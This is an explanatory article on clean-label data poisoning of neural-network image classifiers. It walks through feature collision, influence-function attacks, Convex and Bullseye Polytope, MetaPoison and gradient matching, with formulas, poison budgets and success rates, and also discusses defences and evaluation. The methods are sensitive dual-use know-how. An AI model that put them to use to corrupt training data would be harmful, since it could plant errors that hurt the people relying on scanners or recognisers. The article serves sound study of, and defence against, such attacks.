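# Clean-label data poisoning and the case for testing neural networks against training-time attacks

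## What clean-label poisoning is and why ordinary tests miss it

In clean-label data poisoning, an attacker makes small changes to some of a machine-learning model's training examples, usually images, while every changed example keeps its correct label. The trained model performs normally on almost everything but makes an error the attacker chose before training began. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) named the attack and demonstrated it on neural networks, the layered models behind most image recognition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces data poisoning in general back to 2006, when researchers used fake network traffic to mislead a program that generated signatures for computer worms.

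The attack bears on what people mean when they call a network robust. The best-known security test for a neural network feeds altered inputs to the trained model and doesn't check the training data. This may be a serious gap for a network that screens luggage, detects malware or recognises faces at a door, though how serious depends on what an attacker can do to the data in practice.

### How developers train and check a classifier

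A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "fish" for a photograph, or "malware" or "harmless" for a file. To build one from a neural network, developers collect examples, label each with its class, and run a training procedure that adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers that determine its output. For each small batch of examples, the procedure computes a loss, which is high when the network's answers disagree with the labels, and then the gradient, which gives the direction to move the weights to reduce the loss. It moves the weights a small step in that direction and goes on to the next batch. Every training example therefore has a small influence on the finished model, and poisoning works by exploiting that influence.

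A network can match its training labels perfectly and still fail on new examples, so developers hold back some labelled examples and measure the share that the trained network classifies correctly. This share is called held-out accuracy (validation accuracy or test accuracy, depending on the stage of development). CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes that many poisoning experiments use, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. ImageNet, the larger standard collection, has over a million training images.

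Inside the network, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. The numbers in the last layer before the final decision make up the feature space. InceptionV3, one of the networks that Shafahi and colleagues attacked, has 2,048 of these numbers, so each picture becomes a point with 2,048 coordinates. Pictures that the network treats as similar lie close together, and the final layer draws boundaries between the classes. Pictures that look different to a person can also be close together in this space. For example, small changes to the pixels in a picture of a dog can place it next to a picture of a fish.

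Whether developers train a network from scratch or use transfer learning matters a good deal to an attacker. In training from scratch, all the weights start at random values. In transfer learning, developers take a network already trained on other data and train only its last layer, or lightly adjust all layers, for the new task. Transfer learning is common where data is scarce, and Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that most of it starts from standard public models. An attacker can download the same model and work out in advance where a poisoned picture will lie in its feature space. The attacker can't do this when the network is trained from scratch, because the feature space takes shape during the training that the attacker is trying to influence.

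### Four attacks and what each one requires

Data poisoning means changing a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. A poison is one altered training example. The simplest way to make one is to change a picture's label and leave the picture alone. An attacker who wants a particular fish classified as a dog could add its picture to the training set with the label "dog", and the network would probably memorise it. Shafahi and colleagues describe this method but point out that it requires control over the labelling, and that a reviewer who looks at the picture and label together will see the mistake.

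Clean-label poisoning does not require that control. Every altered example still has the label that a careful human, or an independent labelling process, would give it. That process can be automatic. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware classifiers, where an attacker can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus signatures then supply the labels. In targeted poisoning, the main subject here, the attacker picks one input, called the target, for the trained model to misclassify. The attacker then makes the poisons by slightly changing ordinary images, called base images, from the class the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. The attacker does not have to alter the target. Shafahi and colleagues illustrate this with a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer cannot edit those emails but can send many of its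 own to people whose mail will end up in the filter's training data.

A backdoor is a learned association that makes a model err on any input containing a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The attacker plants the association during training and must add the trigger to an input when the model is in use. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control at both stages. However, the attacker does not have to choose a target input beforehand. Early backdoor attacks changed the labels of the poisoned training examples, but later ones can also work with clean labels.

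An adversarial example is an input that someone alters, usually very slightly, so that an already trained model gets it wrong. Using one is called an evasion attack. The attacker does not need access to the training data but must be able to change the model's input when it is in use. *X-Adv* (2023) does this with physical objects that fool X-ray luggage detectors.

What the attacker must be able to change in each case:

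| Attack | Training inputs | Training labels | Inputs in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing labels | No | Yes | No |
| Clean-label targeted poisoning | Yes, slightly | No | No |
| Backdoor | Yes | Often, though not in clean-label versions | Yes, to add the trigger |
| Adversarial example | No | No | Yes |

The literature uses these terms less strictly than the table does. Some papers on targeted poisoning say that the target gains a "backdoor" into the wrong class, although the attack uses no trigger.

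### One bag and a luggage scanner

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) explains the threat using the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage. An attacker wants the system to pass one particular bag as safe, but can alter only a small part of the training set and cannot control the labels.

The attacker starts with base images, which are training images of other people's bags that really are safe. A program adjusts their pixels so that training on them also pushes the network towards calling the attacker's bag safe. In the formal version of this scenario, the attacker can alter some fraction of the training images, usually less than 1%, and can change each pixel only up to a limit called the perturbation bound. One of the paper's demonstrations alters 0.1% of the training images with a bound of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the full range.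 In a training set of a million scans, that would be a thousand slightly grainy images of safe bags.

In the scenario, a human observer then checks the whole training set, and the altered images pass and receive their correct labels. Even a careful reviewer could pass them, because each image shows a safe bag, "safe" is the correct label, and the set contains no picture of the attacker's bag. Reviewers also do badly when they are looking for tampering. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons whose labels were intact.

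The developers now train the network normally, measure its accuracy on validation images, find nothing unusual and deploy it. The network works properly until the attacker's bag reaches the scanner, when it classifies the bag as safe.

*Witches' Brew* tests this kind of attack on ordinary photographs, not on a luggage scanner. In its main illustration, a network labels an otter as a Labrador retriever. An airport would probably be harder to attack, for two reasons. The program that makes the poisons needs the exact target image, and the attacker can only partly control the angle at which a real bag lies on the belt. Human inspectors also still help check luggage. But the scenario does not depend on a corrupt reviewer or a sloppy test, and its developers followed normal practice.

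### Why held-out accuracy does not reveal the error

Suppose the developers test on 10,000 images that happen to include the target, which makes the attack easier to detect. A clean network gets 9,442 right, an accuracy of 94.42%. A poisoned network that gives the same answers except on the target gets 9,441 right, which lowers the accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 94.41%.

Changing only the random seed can shift accuracy by more than one extra error. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times and changed only the seed, which governs things like the starting weights and the order of the images. The average accuracy was the 94.42% used above. The standard deviation was about 0.15 percentage points, or 15 images out of 10,000, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points.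 To detect one extra error by comparing average accuracies, at two standard errors, developers would need to train roughly 1,800 networks on the poisoned data and another 1,800 on a clean copy. Developers who had a clean copy would not need the test, because they could train on that copy instead.

Checking the mistakes one at a time does not help much either, because the clean network already makes 558 of them and they change from run to run. Jordan shows one test image that 36% of the trained networks got right and another that 61% got right. A wrong answer on a single image could therefore be ordinary variation between training runs. Repeated retraining could expose a target that clean networks nearly always get right, but someone would first have to suspect that image.

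Normally, though, the target is not in the test set, because the bag belongs to the attacker and the developers have never seen it. The error then has no effect on the test score. Even a perfect score would not show that the scanner makes no mistakes. If a scanner misjudges 3 bags in every 10,000, a random test set of 10,000 still has about a 5% chance of containing none of the bags it misjudges, since (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05. So at the usual 95% confidence, 10,000 correct answers out of 10,000 rule out only error rates above 0.03%. At an airport that handles a million bags, an error rate of 0.03% would mean 300 mistakes, and the attacker needs only one.

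Poisons usually don't damage a model's overall performance enough to be noticed. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, attribute this to the size of deep networks, which can memorise odd examples without getting noticeably worse on the rest. In the transfer-learning experiment of Shafahi and colleagues, test accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, or about two images in a test set of 1,099.

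Cruder poisoning often does lower test accuracy. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared random label changes with a backdoor on small classical models. With 20% of the labels changed, the accuracy of logistic regression on handwritten digits dropped from 90.05% to 83.00%. With a backdoor in the same share of the data, accuracy stayed at 89.80%, while nearly 99% of the images that carried the trigger were assigned to the attacker's class. The clean test images had no trigger, so they didn't activate the backdoor. This backdoor used a visible white square and false labels, so the result is little evidence of how easily a reviewer would miss clean-label poisons, but it does show that an attack can succeed with almost no loss of accuracy. Even random label changes didn't always lower accuracy much. A random forest in the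 same study lost less than one percentage point with 20% of its labels changed.

Testing with adversarial examples does not solve the problem. Such a test usually alters held-out images and measures the share that the network still classifies correctly. The result is again an average over images the developers have, which do not include the attacker's bag.

### Four questions for judging an attack

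Laboratory attacks rely on very different assumptions, and a high success rate can depend on conditions that no outsider could create. Asking the same four questions about each attack makes it possible to compare them.

- What did the attacker have to control? This includes what the attacker had to know. In a white-box setting the attacker knows the victim's model, and in a black-box setting the attacker does not. The attacker in *Witches' Brew* falls in between, knowing the network's architecture but not its starting weights or the order of the training images.
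- How much poison was needed? The poison budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker may alter or add, and it means little without the perturbation bound and the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the trained model gives the answer the attacker wanted. Even the success rate needs care. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that an average over randomly chosen targets mixes easy ones with hard ones, and an attacker with one bag to get through cannot swap it for an easier target.
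- What would an ordinary test before deployment have shown? For targeted poisoning the answer is usually a normal accuracy figure, but an attack that costs several points of accuracy is a much smaller threat.
- What would have caught it? Candidates include filters that look for poisons, training methods that limit the influence of any one example, and certificates, which are proofs that a prediction cannot change if at most a stated amount of the training data was poisoned. For their own attack, Geiping and colleagues put little faith in human review or in filters that search for outliers. They recommend securing the whole route by which data reaches the model.

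## The 2018 Poison Frogs experiments

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) used a harmless-looking training image to make a neural network commit a chosen error, a year before clean-label poisoning had a name. They were mainly trying to explain why a neural network gives a particular answer. They used influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s and 1980s that estimates how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more or had slightly different values, without refitting the model. Developers can use influence functions to find the training images that contributed most to an answer, but attackers can also use them to work out how to alter a training image so that the answer becomes wrong.

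### Influence functions as an attack

The attacker needs to know how each pixel of a training image z affects the loss on the target. Up to a constant, the estimate is

−∇θL(target)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇x∇θL(z)

where L is the loss, θ stands for the network's weights and x for the pixels of z. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how strongly the training data as a whole resists a change in the weights. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor gives the effect of a pixel change on the gradient that z contributes to training. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns this into a change in the trained weights, and the first factor turns the change in the weights into a change in the loss on the target. The attack moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises this loss, retrains the model, and repeats.

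Koh and Liang tried this on InceptionV3, retraining only the last layer to tell dogs from fish with 900 training images of each. The clean network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They then targeted each of those 591 images in turn. Altering one training image flipped the network's answer in 335 cases (57%), altering two flipped it in 77%, and altering ten flipped it in all but one. In a separate test, a change to a single training image flipped the answer on 16 of 30 photographs of Koh's dog.

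Earlier attacks of the same mathematical form, on simpler models, had needed visible changes to the training data. In this attack the changes were invisible, because every altered picture had to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original. Saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit image file would have erased the changes, so an outsider who can only upload pictures could not have carried out the attack in this form. It still shows how sensitive a network can be to its training data.

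The altered images were easier to spot in feature space, where they moved about as far as the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. Koh and Liang noted that a defender might detect the attack there, and they expected the attack to get harder as the training set grows. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that a recent attack called Infusion also uses influence functions to choose and alter training examples, but changes behaviour reliably only in image models.

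### Colliding with the target in feature space

Shafahi and colleagues took up the same dog-and-fish task and dropped the influence estimate. They looked instead for a picture that resembles a dog to a person but that the network can hardly distinguish from the target fish. The poison p is the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the target, b is the base image, and f(x) is the position of x in the network's feature space. The first term is the squared distance between the poison and the target in feature space. The second is the squared distance between the poison and the base image in pixels. A larger constant β keeps the poison looking more like the base image but farther from the target's features. The method is called feature collision because the poison and the target end up in almost the same place in feature space.

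The program starts with the base image and alternates between two steps:

1. The forward step calculates how each pixel affects the distance to the target in feature space, then moves the pixels a little in the direction that reduces it. The step size is λ.
2. The backward step pulls the result x̂ back towards the base image, by replacing it with (x̂ + λβb)/(1 + λβ). This is a weighted average. If λβ is 0.25, for example, the new picture is 80% x̂ and 20% base image.

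In the dog-and-fish experiment, the program stopped after 1,000 rounds, or earlier if the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space. Three units was the smallest distance between any two training images in that space. To run the program, the attacker needs f, the exact pretrained network with its weights, but does not need to see the rest of the victim's training data.

A network with one feature shows why the poison works. Suppose that every dog in the training set has a feature value between 0 and 1, every fish has one between 9.5 and 10, and the classifier puts its boundary halfway between the nearest dog and the nearest fish, at 5.25. The target is an unusual fish with a value of 8, which the classifier labels correctly. The attacker then adds an altered picture of a dog, correctly labelled "dog", with a value of 7.9. The boundary moves to 8.7, halfway between this dog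 and the nearest fish at 9.5. The classifier now calls the target a dog but still labels every other dog and fish correctly. Training does not correct the error because the target is not in the training set and so adds nothing to the loss.

### One poison and a retrained last layer

In the full experiment, Shafahi and colleagues used 1,800 clean training images and one poison image, and retrained the last layer of InceptionV3 from random values. They did this 1,099 times, each with a different test image as the target. The attack succeeded every time, and the network's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Test accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and 0.4 at worst. The poison rotated the decision boundary by an average of 23 degrees. Most of this rotation happened in the first pass over the training data, so the attack might well succeed even against a victim who trains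 briefly or with poorly chosen settings.

The 100% success rate is suspiciously high, and the small training set explains much of it. In the one-feature example, the attack needed a gap between the target and the other fish. If the target had been at 9.7, in the middle of its class, no single cut could have put a poison at 9.7 on the dogs' side and left all the fish on the other. The real last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 training examples. This is like solving 1,801 equations with 2,048 unknowns, so as long as no image appears twice, the layer can fit every training label, including the dog label on a poison that sits among the fish. The target's features are almost the same as the poison's, so the target is classified as a dog too.

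When Shafahi and colleagues added a third class, cats, all 100 of their attacks still succeeded. The training set now had 2,700 clean images, but the last layer had 6,144 weights, 2,048 for each class. They warn that complete success is not generally possible in transfer learning. A single poisoned image would be much less able to change the classifier if the developer had far more training examples than weights, and later tests on other tasks found much lower success rates.

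The comparison with the earlier attack's 57% success rate also needs care. Shafahi and colleagues repeated their test with a perturbation bound of 2 on a 0–255 scale, which they describe as the limit in the 2017 influence-function experiment, and again succeeded every time. But the 2017 attack could only make changes that rounding would remove, which is a tighter limit. It also altered an existing training image, while the 2018 attack added a new one. Feature collision is clearly simpler and probably stronger, but these two percentages do not measure how much stronger.

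The hardest part for an attacker is knowing the network. The poison is only one of 1,801 training images, or less than 0.06% of the set. Its weakness is that it is labelled "dog" but lies among fish images in feature space. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a filter that looks for this mismatch between an image's label and those of its neighbours.

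Later attacks have reused the method on other systems with a fixed, known feature space. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on a reward model that scores computer-generated images by how much people would like them. Feature collision works against the model's image encoder, which its developers left unchanged.

### Retraining all the layers

In their second set of experiments, Shafahi and colleagues let training adjust every layer, which they call end-to-end training. The victim was a scaled-down version of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, that had already been trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 to a test accuracy of 74.5%. They added the poison and trained for ten more passes over the data. This training started from the network's existing weights rather than from scratch, and the attacker could use those same weights to make the poisons.

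A single poison failed when all of the network's layers were retrained. The target was a picture of an airplane and the poison was an altered picture of a frog. Before retraining, the two were in the same place in feature space. Afterwards, the poison was back among the frogs, the airplane was still among the airplanes, and the decision boundary had hardly moved. The poison had exploited flaws in the network's early layers, which respond to simple patterns in the pixels. When only the last layer could change, training had to rotate the boundary to fit the poison's label, but when all the layers could change, it corrected the flaws instead.

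To keep the poison and the target close together in feature space, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before running the feature-collision program. With an overlay of opacity γ, every pixel becomes γ times the target's value plus (1 − γ) times the base image's value. At 30% opacity, the poison contains part of the airplane image, which makes it much harder for the early layers to learn patterns that move the poison toward the frogs without moving the airplane too.

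The experiments also used many poisons, each made from a different base image. To resist the attack, the network would have to learn features that separate all of them from the target. In the successful attacks it did not, and retraining moved the target into the base class along with the poisons. The last layer's decision boundary still turned by only a fraction of a degree. Poisoning can therefore cause the same kind of error by changing the network's features as by moving the boundary, and a defender who watched only the boundary would miss the change in features.

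The success rate rose with the number of poisons. With 50 poisons, or 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images, about 60% of the attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. Shafahi and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the network misclassified the bird as anything else. Each point on their curve comes from only 30 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 42% and 75%. The clean network already misclassified roughly 2,550 test images, so one more error would have been hard to notice.

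Unusual targets were easier to attack. With 50 poisons, the attack succeeded on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the clean network recognised with the least confidence, compared with 53% of randomly chosen airplanes. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* found a larger difference when it ranked targets by how reliably networks trained on clean data recognised them. In transfer learning, feature collision succeeded on 28% of the least reliably recognised targets and 1% of the most reliably recognised ones.

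In tests against one airplane, the attack failed when Shafahi and colleagues left out any part of the recipe. It failed without the overlay, with the overlay but without the feature-collision step, and when all 50 poisons came from the same frog. They compare this last case to adversarial training, a defence against altered inputs.

### Is an image with a 30% overlay still clean?

An overlay changes a picture far more than the perturbation bounds in other experiments allow. If a pixel has the value 200 in the base image and 50 in the target, a 30% overlay lowers it by 45, to 155, while the limit in the previous section's luggage example was 8.

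The poison is still clean-label only if a careful person would give it the label it carries. According to Shafahi and colleagues, a 30% overlay is often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10 images, and an unsuspecting labeller would almost certainly still call the picture a frog. At 50% the overlay is noticeable. They judged this by eye and report no test with human labellers. In an appendix they say that the poisons for airplane targets "do not always look clean" compared with those for birds. Peri and colleagues say only that the picture keeps its label when the opacity is "sufficiently low".

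CIFAR-10 also makes the overlay easier to hide because its pictures are only 32 pixels wide and already look blurred. A faint second object would probably stand out more in a full-size photograph. A labeller who sees one picture at a time and does not know the target may notice nothing odd, but someone who looked at the 50 poisons side by side might see the same faint bird in every dog picture.

For larger pictures, Shafahi and colleagues suggest putting the target where it would look natural, such as an airplane in the sky behind a frog. An attacker who wants a face recogniser to mistake Bob for Alice could add Bob to group photographs that include Alice. The label "Alice" would be correct but incomplete, so a reviewer would have no obvious reason to reject it.

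Most of the 30% overlays probably meet the definition of clean-label poisoning, because the picture still shows mainly a frog or a dog. But a correctly labeled picture can still look altered. The attack on the last layer alone worked with pixel changes of at most 2 out of 255, so its images are much more likely to escape careful inspection.

### Surrounding the target when the network is unknown

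Feature collision can also fail when the attacker does not know the victim's network, because a poison that lies close to the target in one network's feature space may lie far from it in another's. In the one-feature example, suppose the poison is at 7.9 in the attacker's network but at 6 in the victim's, with everything else unchanged. The victim's boundary then moves only to 7.75, so the victim's network still classifies the target at 8 as a fish.

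Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, first tried making each poison collide with the target in several networks at once. The poison had to match the target in hundreds or thousands of numbers for every network, and the program often achieved this by drawing the target into the picture. When they made poisons from photographs of hooks, with a fish as the target, one poison showed the fish's tail and another showed almost the whole fish.

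Their alternative, Convex Polytope, uses several poisons that only have to surround the target, so none of them needs to match it. If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1, then any linear classifier that gives all the poisons the same label must also give it to the target. This is because the region a linear classifier assigns to a class is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any of its points. The possible weighted averages form a shape called a convex polytope. For two poisons this is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle.

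Suppose the attacker places two poisons at 7 and 9, on either side of the target at 8. Even if they lie at 6 and 8.5 in the victim's network, the boundary has to move to 9 to fit both, which still leaves the target on the wrong side. With one feature, a single poison at 9 would have the same effect. With thousands of features, the attacker cannot tell which direction the boundary will approach from, and surrounding the target covers every direction.

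The attacker does not have the victim's network and so trains substitutes. Zhu and colleagues used up to 18, three from each of six network designs. Their program alternates between two steps. It finds the weights for each substitute that bring the weighted average of the poisons closest to the target, then adjusts the poisons' pixels to bring that average closer in all the substitutes at once. After every adjustment, it cuts back any pixel change that exceeds the perturbation bound. It also switches off random parts of each substitute, a technique called dropout, so that the poisons have to work on many slightly different networks.

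In the main test, the victim retrained the last layer on 500 images, five of which were poisoned ships, and the target was a frog. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time against any of the eight victim networks. Convex Polytope succeeded close to or more than half the time against most of them. When the victim retrained all the layers, surrounding the target in the last layer's feature space almost never worked. Surrounding it at several depths of the network raised the success rate above 60% for victims whose design was among the substitute networks. GoogLeNet, which had a quite different design and was not among the substitutes, remained very hard to attack.

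Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found a flaw in this search. Once the target is just inside the polytope, moving it further in does not improve the program's objective. Poisons at 7.9 and 8.9 surround a target at 8, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but a small shift in the victim's feature space could leave the target outside. Bullseye Polytope gives each of the k poisons a weight of 1/k, so the program has to make their average match the target. Poisons at 7 and 9 would meet this condition and leave a margin of 1 on each side.

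Fixing the weights also skips the slowest part of the calculation, so 4,000 rounds took 47 minutes on average instead of 1,002 when the victim retrained the last layer. Averaging over several random dropout patterns raised the success rate by about 7 percentage points when the victim retrained the last layer and by about 27 when the victim retrained the whole network. To check that centring the target, and not just fixing the weights in advance, made the attack more successful, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine sets of unequal fixed weights. The success rate generally rose as the weights became more equal.

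In a shorter run, using ten poisons instead of three also raised the success rate, from 28% to about 58%, while accuracy on clean test images fell by only 0.3 percentage points. When the attacker does know the pretrained network, Bullseye Polytope can succeed far more often than feature collision. In 2026 tests by Han and colleagues, with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95–100% of trials and feature collision in 15–35%.

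Bullseye Polytope also reduces the need for the exact target image, which would matter for a bag that can lie at any angle on a scanner belt. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this with photographs of cars on a turntable. They aimed the poisons at the average features of five views of a car rather than one, and still used only five poisons. The victim network then misclassified about 50% of the views the attacker had not used, an improvement of more than 16 percentage points.

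Much of this success depends on the data used to train the substitutes. In most of these tests, the attacker trained them on the same images the victim had used for pretraining. When Aghakhani and colleagues gave the attacker entirely different images from the same collection, Bullseye Polytope lost nearly all its advantage over Convex Polytope, and both succeeded only 20–25% of the time.

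## Poisoning networks trained from scratch

Feature collision and its successors design poisons for an existing feature space, but a network trained from scratch does not have one yet when the attacker makes the poisons. The attacker can train a substitute network and design the poisons for that, but the victim's network will arrange its features differently. The victim's network also trains on the poisons, which tends to move each poison's features back towards those of other images with the same label, as happened to the frog in the airplane experiment.

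In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) found that feature collision failed at every poison budget against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. But Geiping and colleagues later ran the feature-collision objective inside their own, more elaborate attack program, with a budget of 1%, and it succeeded 52.5% of the time against a six-layer network with a perturbation bound of 32. Against ResNet-18, a common 18-layer design, with a bound of 16, it succeeded only 1.25% of the time. The Bullseye Polytope objective fell from 78.75% to 3.75% between the same two settings. Because both the network and the bound changed, these figures don't show which mattered more.

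### Choosing poisons by their effect on training

An attacker without a feature space to aim at can still ask which poisons would lead training to the desired error. Huang and colleagues write this as two problems, one inside the other:

choose X_p to minimise L_adv(x_t, y_adv; θ\*(X_p)),

where θ\*(X_p) is the θ that minimises L_train(X_c ∪ X_p, Y; θ)

Here X_p stands for the poisons, each within the perturbation bound of its base image, X_c for the clean training images, and Y for the correct labels of both. The attacker's loss L_adv is low when the network classifies the target x_t as y_adv, the class the attacker wants. The second line is ordinary training, which turns the data into weights θ\*. The developer solves this problem without knowing about the attacker's problem in the first line. Together, the two lines form a bilevel, or two-level, optimisation problem. Zhao and colleagues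 list bilevel optimisation alongside feature collision as a way to poison data without changing the labels.

It is hard to work out how a change to a poison affects the trained weights. An attacker could change one pixel value slightly, train a network, and see whether the attacker's loss fell, but 500 poisons of CIFAR-10 size contain about 1.5 million pixel values, and each would need its own training run. Calculus can give all these effects at once, but this requires tracing them back through every training step, and numerical errors grow along the way. In the experiments of Huang and colleagues, there would be roughly 100,000 steps. Muñoz-González and colleagues tried a shortened version of this calculation in 2017, found that it did not work on deep networks, and concluded that these networks resist poisoning better than simpler models.

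Even solving the problem exactly for one training run would not be enough, because poisons fitted to one set of starting weights and one order of images may have no effect in the next run.

### Looking two training steps ahead

MetaPoison, the attack that Huang and colleagues built, replaces the full training run with two steps of it. Starting from a partly trained network with weights θ₀, it calculates

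θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇θL_train(θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇θL_train(θ₁)

new X_p = X_p − β∇L_adv(θ₂), with this last gradient taken over the poisons' pixels

The constant α sets the size of the training steps, and β sets the size of the pixel changes. The poisons are part of the training data, so θ₂ depends on their pixels, and the program can calculate which pixel changes would lower the attacker's loss two training steps later.

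For example, suppose a network has one weight, which starts at 0, and its score for a picture is the weight times the picture's only pixel. The poison has a pixel value of 1, and the correct score for its label is 1. If the loss is half the squared error and α is 0.1, two training steps raise the weight to 0.19. With a pixel value of 1.1, they raise it to about 0.207. An attacker can therefore raise the target's score by making the poison's pixel slightly brighter.

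Poisons made with a single network turned out to be ineffective, because they suited only that network at that moment in its training. MetaPoison therefore uses 24 surrogate networks, which the attacker trains as stand-ins for the victim's. They are staggered by epoch, an epoch being one pass over the training data, so that one has barely started and another has had more than 20 epochs. Each round then goes as follows:

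1. The program copies each surrogate, trains the copy for two steps on data that includes the poisons, and records the attacker's loss.
2. It averages the 24 losses, adjusts the poisons' pixels to lower the average, and cuts back any change that exceeds the bounds.
3. It trains each original surrogate for one more epoch on clean data. A surrogate that reaches the last epoch starts again from new random weights.

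The staggering matters because the victim can encounter a poison at any point in training, and the poison has to push the weights in a useful direction each time. Re-initialising the surrogates exposes the poisons to many different starting weights instead of the same 24. When Huang and colleagues kept the original starting weights, average success fell from 60% to 51% over 100 victim training runs. They call the gain from re-initialising modest but significant. If each figure comes from 100 runs, however, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the 9-point gap could be chance. The evidence for using many surrogates is stronger, since success rose from almost nothing with one surrogate and levelled off at around 24.

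Looking two steps ahead was enough to make poisons that worked over 200 epochs, because their small push on the weights added up over the full training run. In one experiment, the attacker's loss two steps ahead fell from about 9 to 4 while the program adjusted the poisons. A network misclassifies the target only when this loss is below zero, so the poisons did not cause the misclassification within two steps, even on the surrogates. Looking one step ahead worked worse than two, while two to nine steps worked about equally well.

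### MetaPoison on CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues limited each pixel change to 8 out of 255 and also allowed a slight shift in colour. In each experiment, they made poisons for ten target images and trained six networks from scratch on each poisoned dataset, for a total of 60 networks.

With 1% of the training images altered (500 images), the attack succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network design and on whether the goal was to get a bird classified as a dog or an airplane as a frog. ResNet20, one of three designs, classified the target bird as a dog in 72% of cases. Success dropped most between 1% and 0.1% of images altered, but some attacks still worked with five altered images, and occasionally with one.

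Because all the poisons came from the dog class, a budget of 1% of the training set meant altering 10% of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training pictures of dogs. Huang and colleagues repeat the existing security advice that no single source should supply a large part of the training set, or even of one class.

The networks' accuracy on validation images barely changed, except when the budget reached 10%. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues trained 72 networks on clean data, 72 with a budget of 0.5% and 72 with a budget of 5%. The three groups' accuracy curves were indistinguishable, all levelling off at about 80%. The groups differed only in their loss on the target, which a developer can't plot without knowing the target.

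The attack also worked when the victim's network differed from the surrogates. Random cropping and flipping of the training images, a standard practice, reduced its success only somewhat. Poisons made with ResNet20 worked more than 70% of the time on the other two designs. Poisons made with VGG13, one of those two, did much worse on ResNet20, so the attacker's choice of surrogate design matters. The attack can also tolerate the loss of some poisons. A random 500 from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 made as a complete set.

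MetaPoison also allows attacks that feature collision does not, because the attacker can choose the outer loss. In one variant, the poisons come from the target's own class and make the network assign the target to a different class. Huang and colleagues imagine people submitting altered photographs of themselves to a face-identification system so that it fails to recognise them later. With a budget of 10%, all the tested networks misclassified the target bird and 95% misclassified the target airplane. In CIFAR-10 this budget covers every picture in the class. That much control is unrealistic for most attackers, but less so for faces, because people may well supply all the pictures of themselves. However, Huang and colleagues tested the attack on birds and airplanes rather than faces, and they counted any wrong answer as a success.

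Another variant spreads the poisons over all ten classes, with 1% of the training set in each. The target then received the attacker's chosen label 40–50% of the time. An attacker might need this approach for a dataset with many classes, where no single class contains enough images.

MetaPoison's main limitation is the amount of computation it needs. Making 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took about six hours on one graphics processor (GPU), which is manageable, but every round involves training steps on all 24 surrogates. Geiping and colleagues estimated that the total is equivalent to nearly 8,900 epochs of normal training, and that poisoning ImageNet this way would take over 500 GPU-days.

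### Imitating a mislabelled target

*Witches' Brew*, by Geiping and colleagues, introduced gradient matching, which avoids simulating the training. The method imitates a cruder attack, in which the attacker adds the target to the training set with the wrong label. That attack works because the mislabelled picture contributes a gradient at every training step, and following this gradient lowers the attacker's loss. A clean-label attacker can't add the mislabelled picture, but can try to make correctly labelled poisons that contribute nearly the same gradient.

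Let g_t be the gradient that the target would produce if it carried the attacker's label, and g_p the sum of the gradients that the poisons produce with their correct labels. The program adjusts the poisons' pixels to minimise

B = 1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Suppose a network has two weights, g_t is (3, 4) and g_p is (4, 3). Both gradients have length 5, and their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25 and B is 0.04. A small training step on the poisons then lowers the attacker's loss 96% as much as a step of equal length on the mislabelled target would.

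The formula ignores the lengths of the gradients, which change greatly during training. Geiping and colleagues also tried matching both length and direction. On ResNet-18 this cut the success rate from 91% to 61%, although it worked better on very narrow networks.

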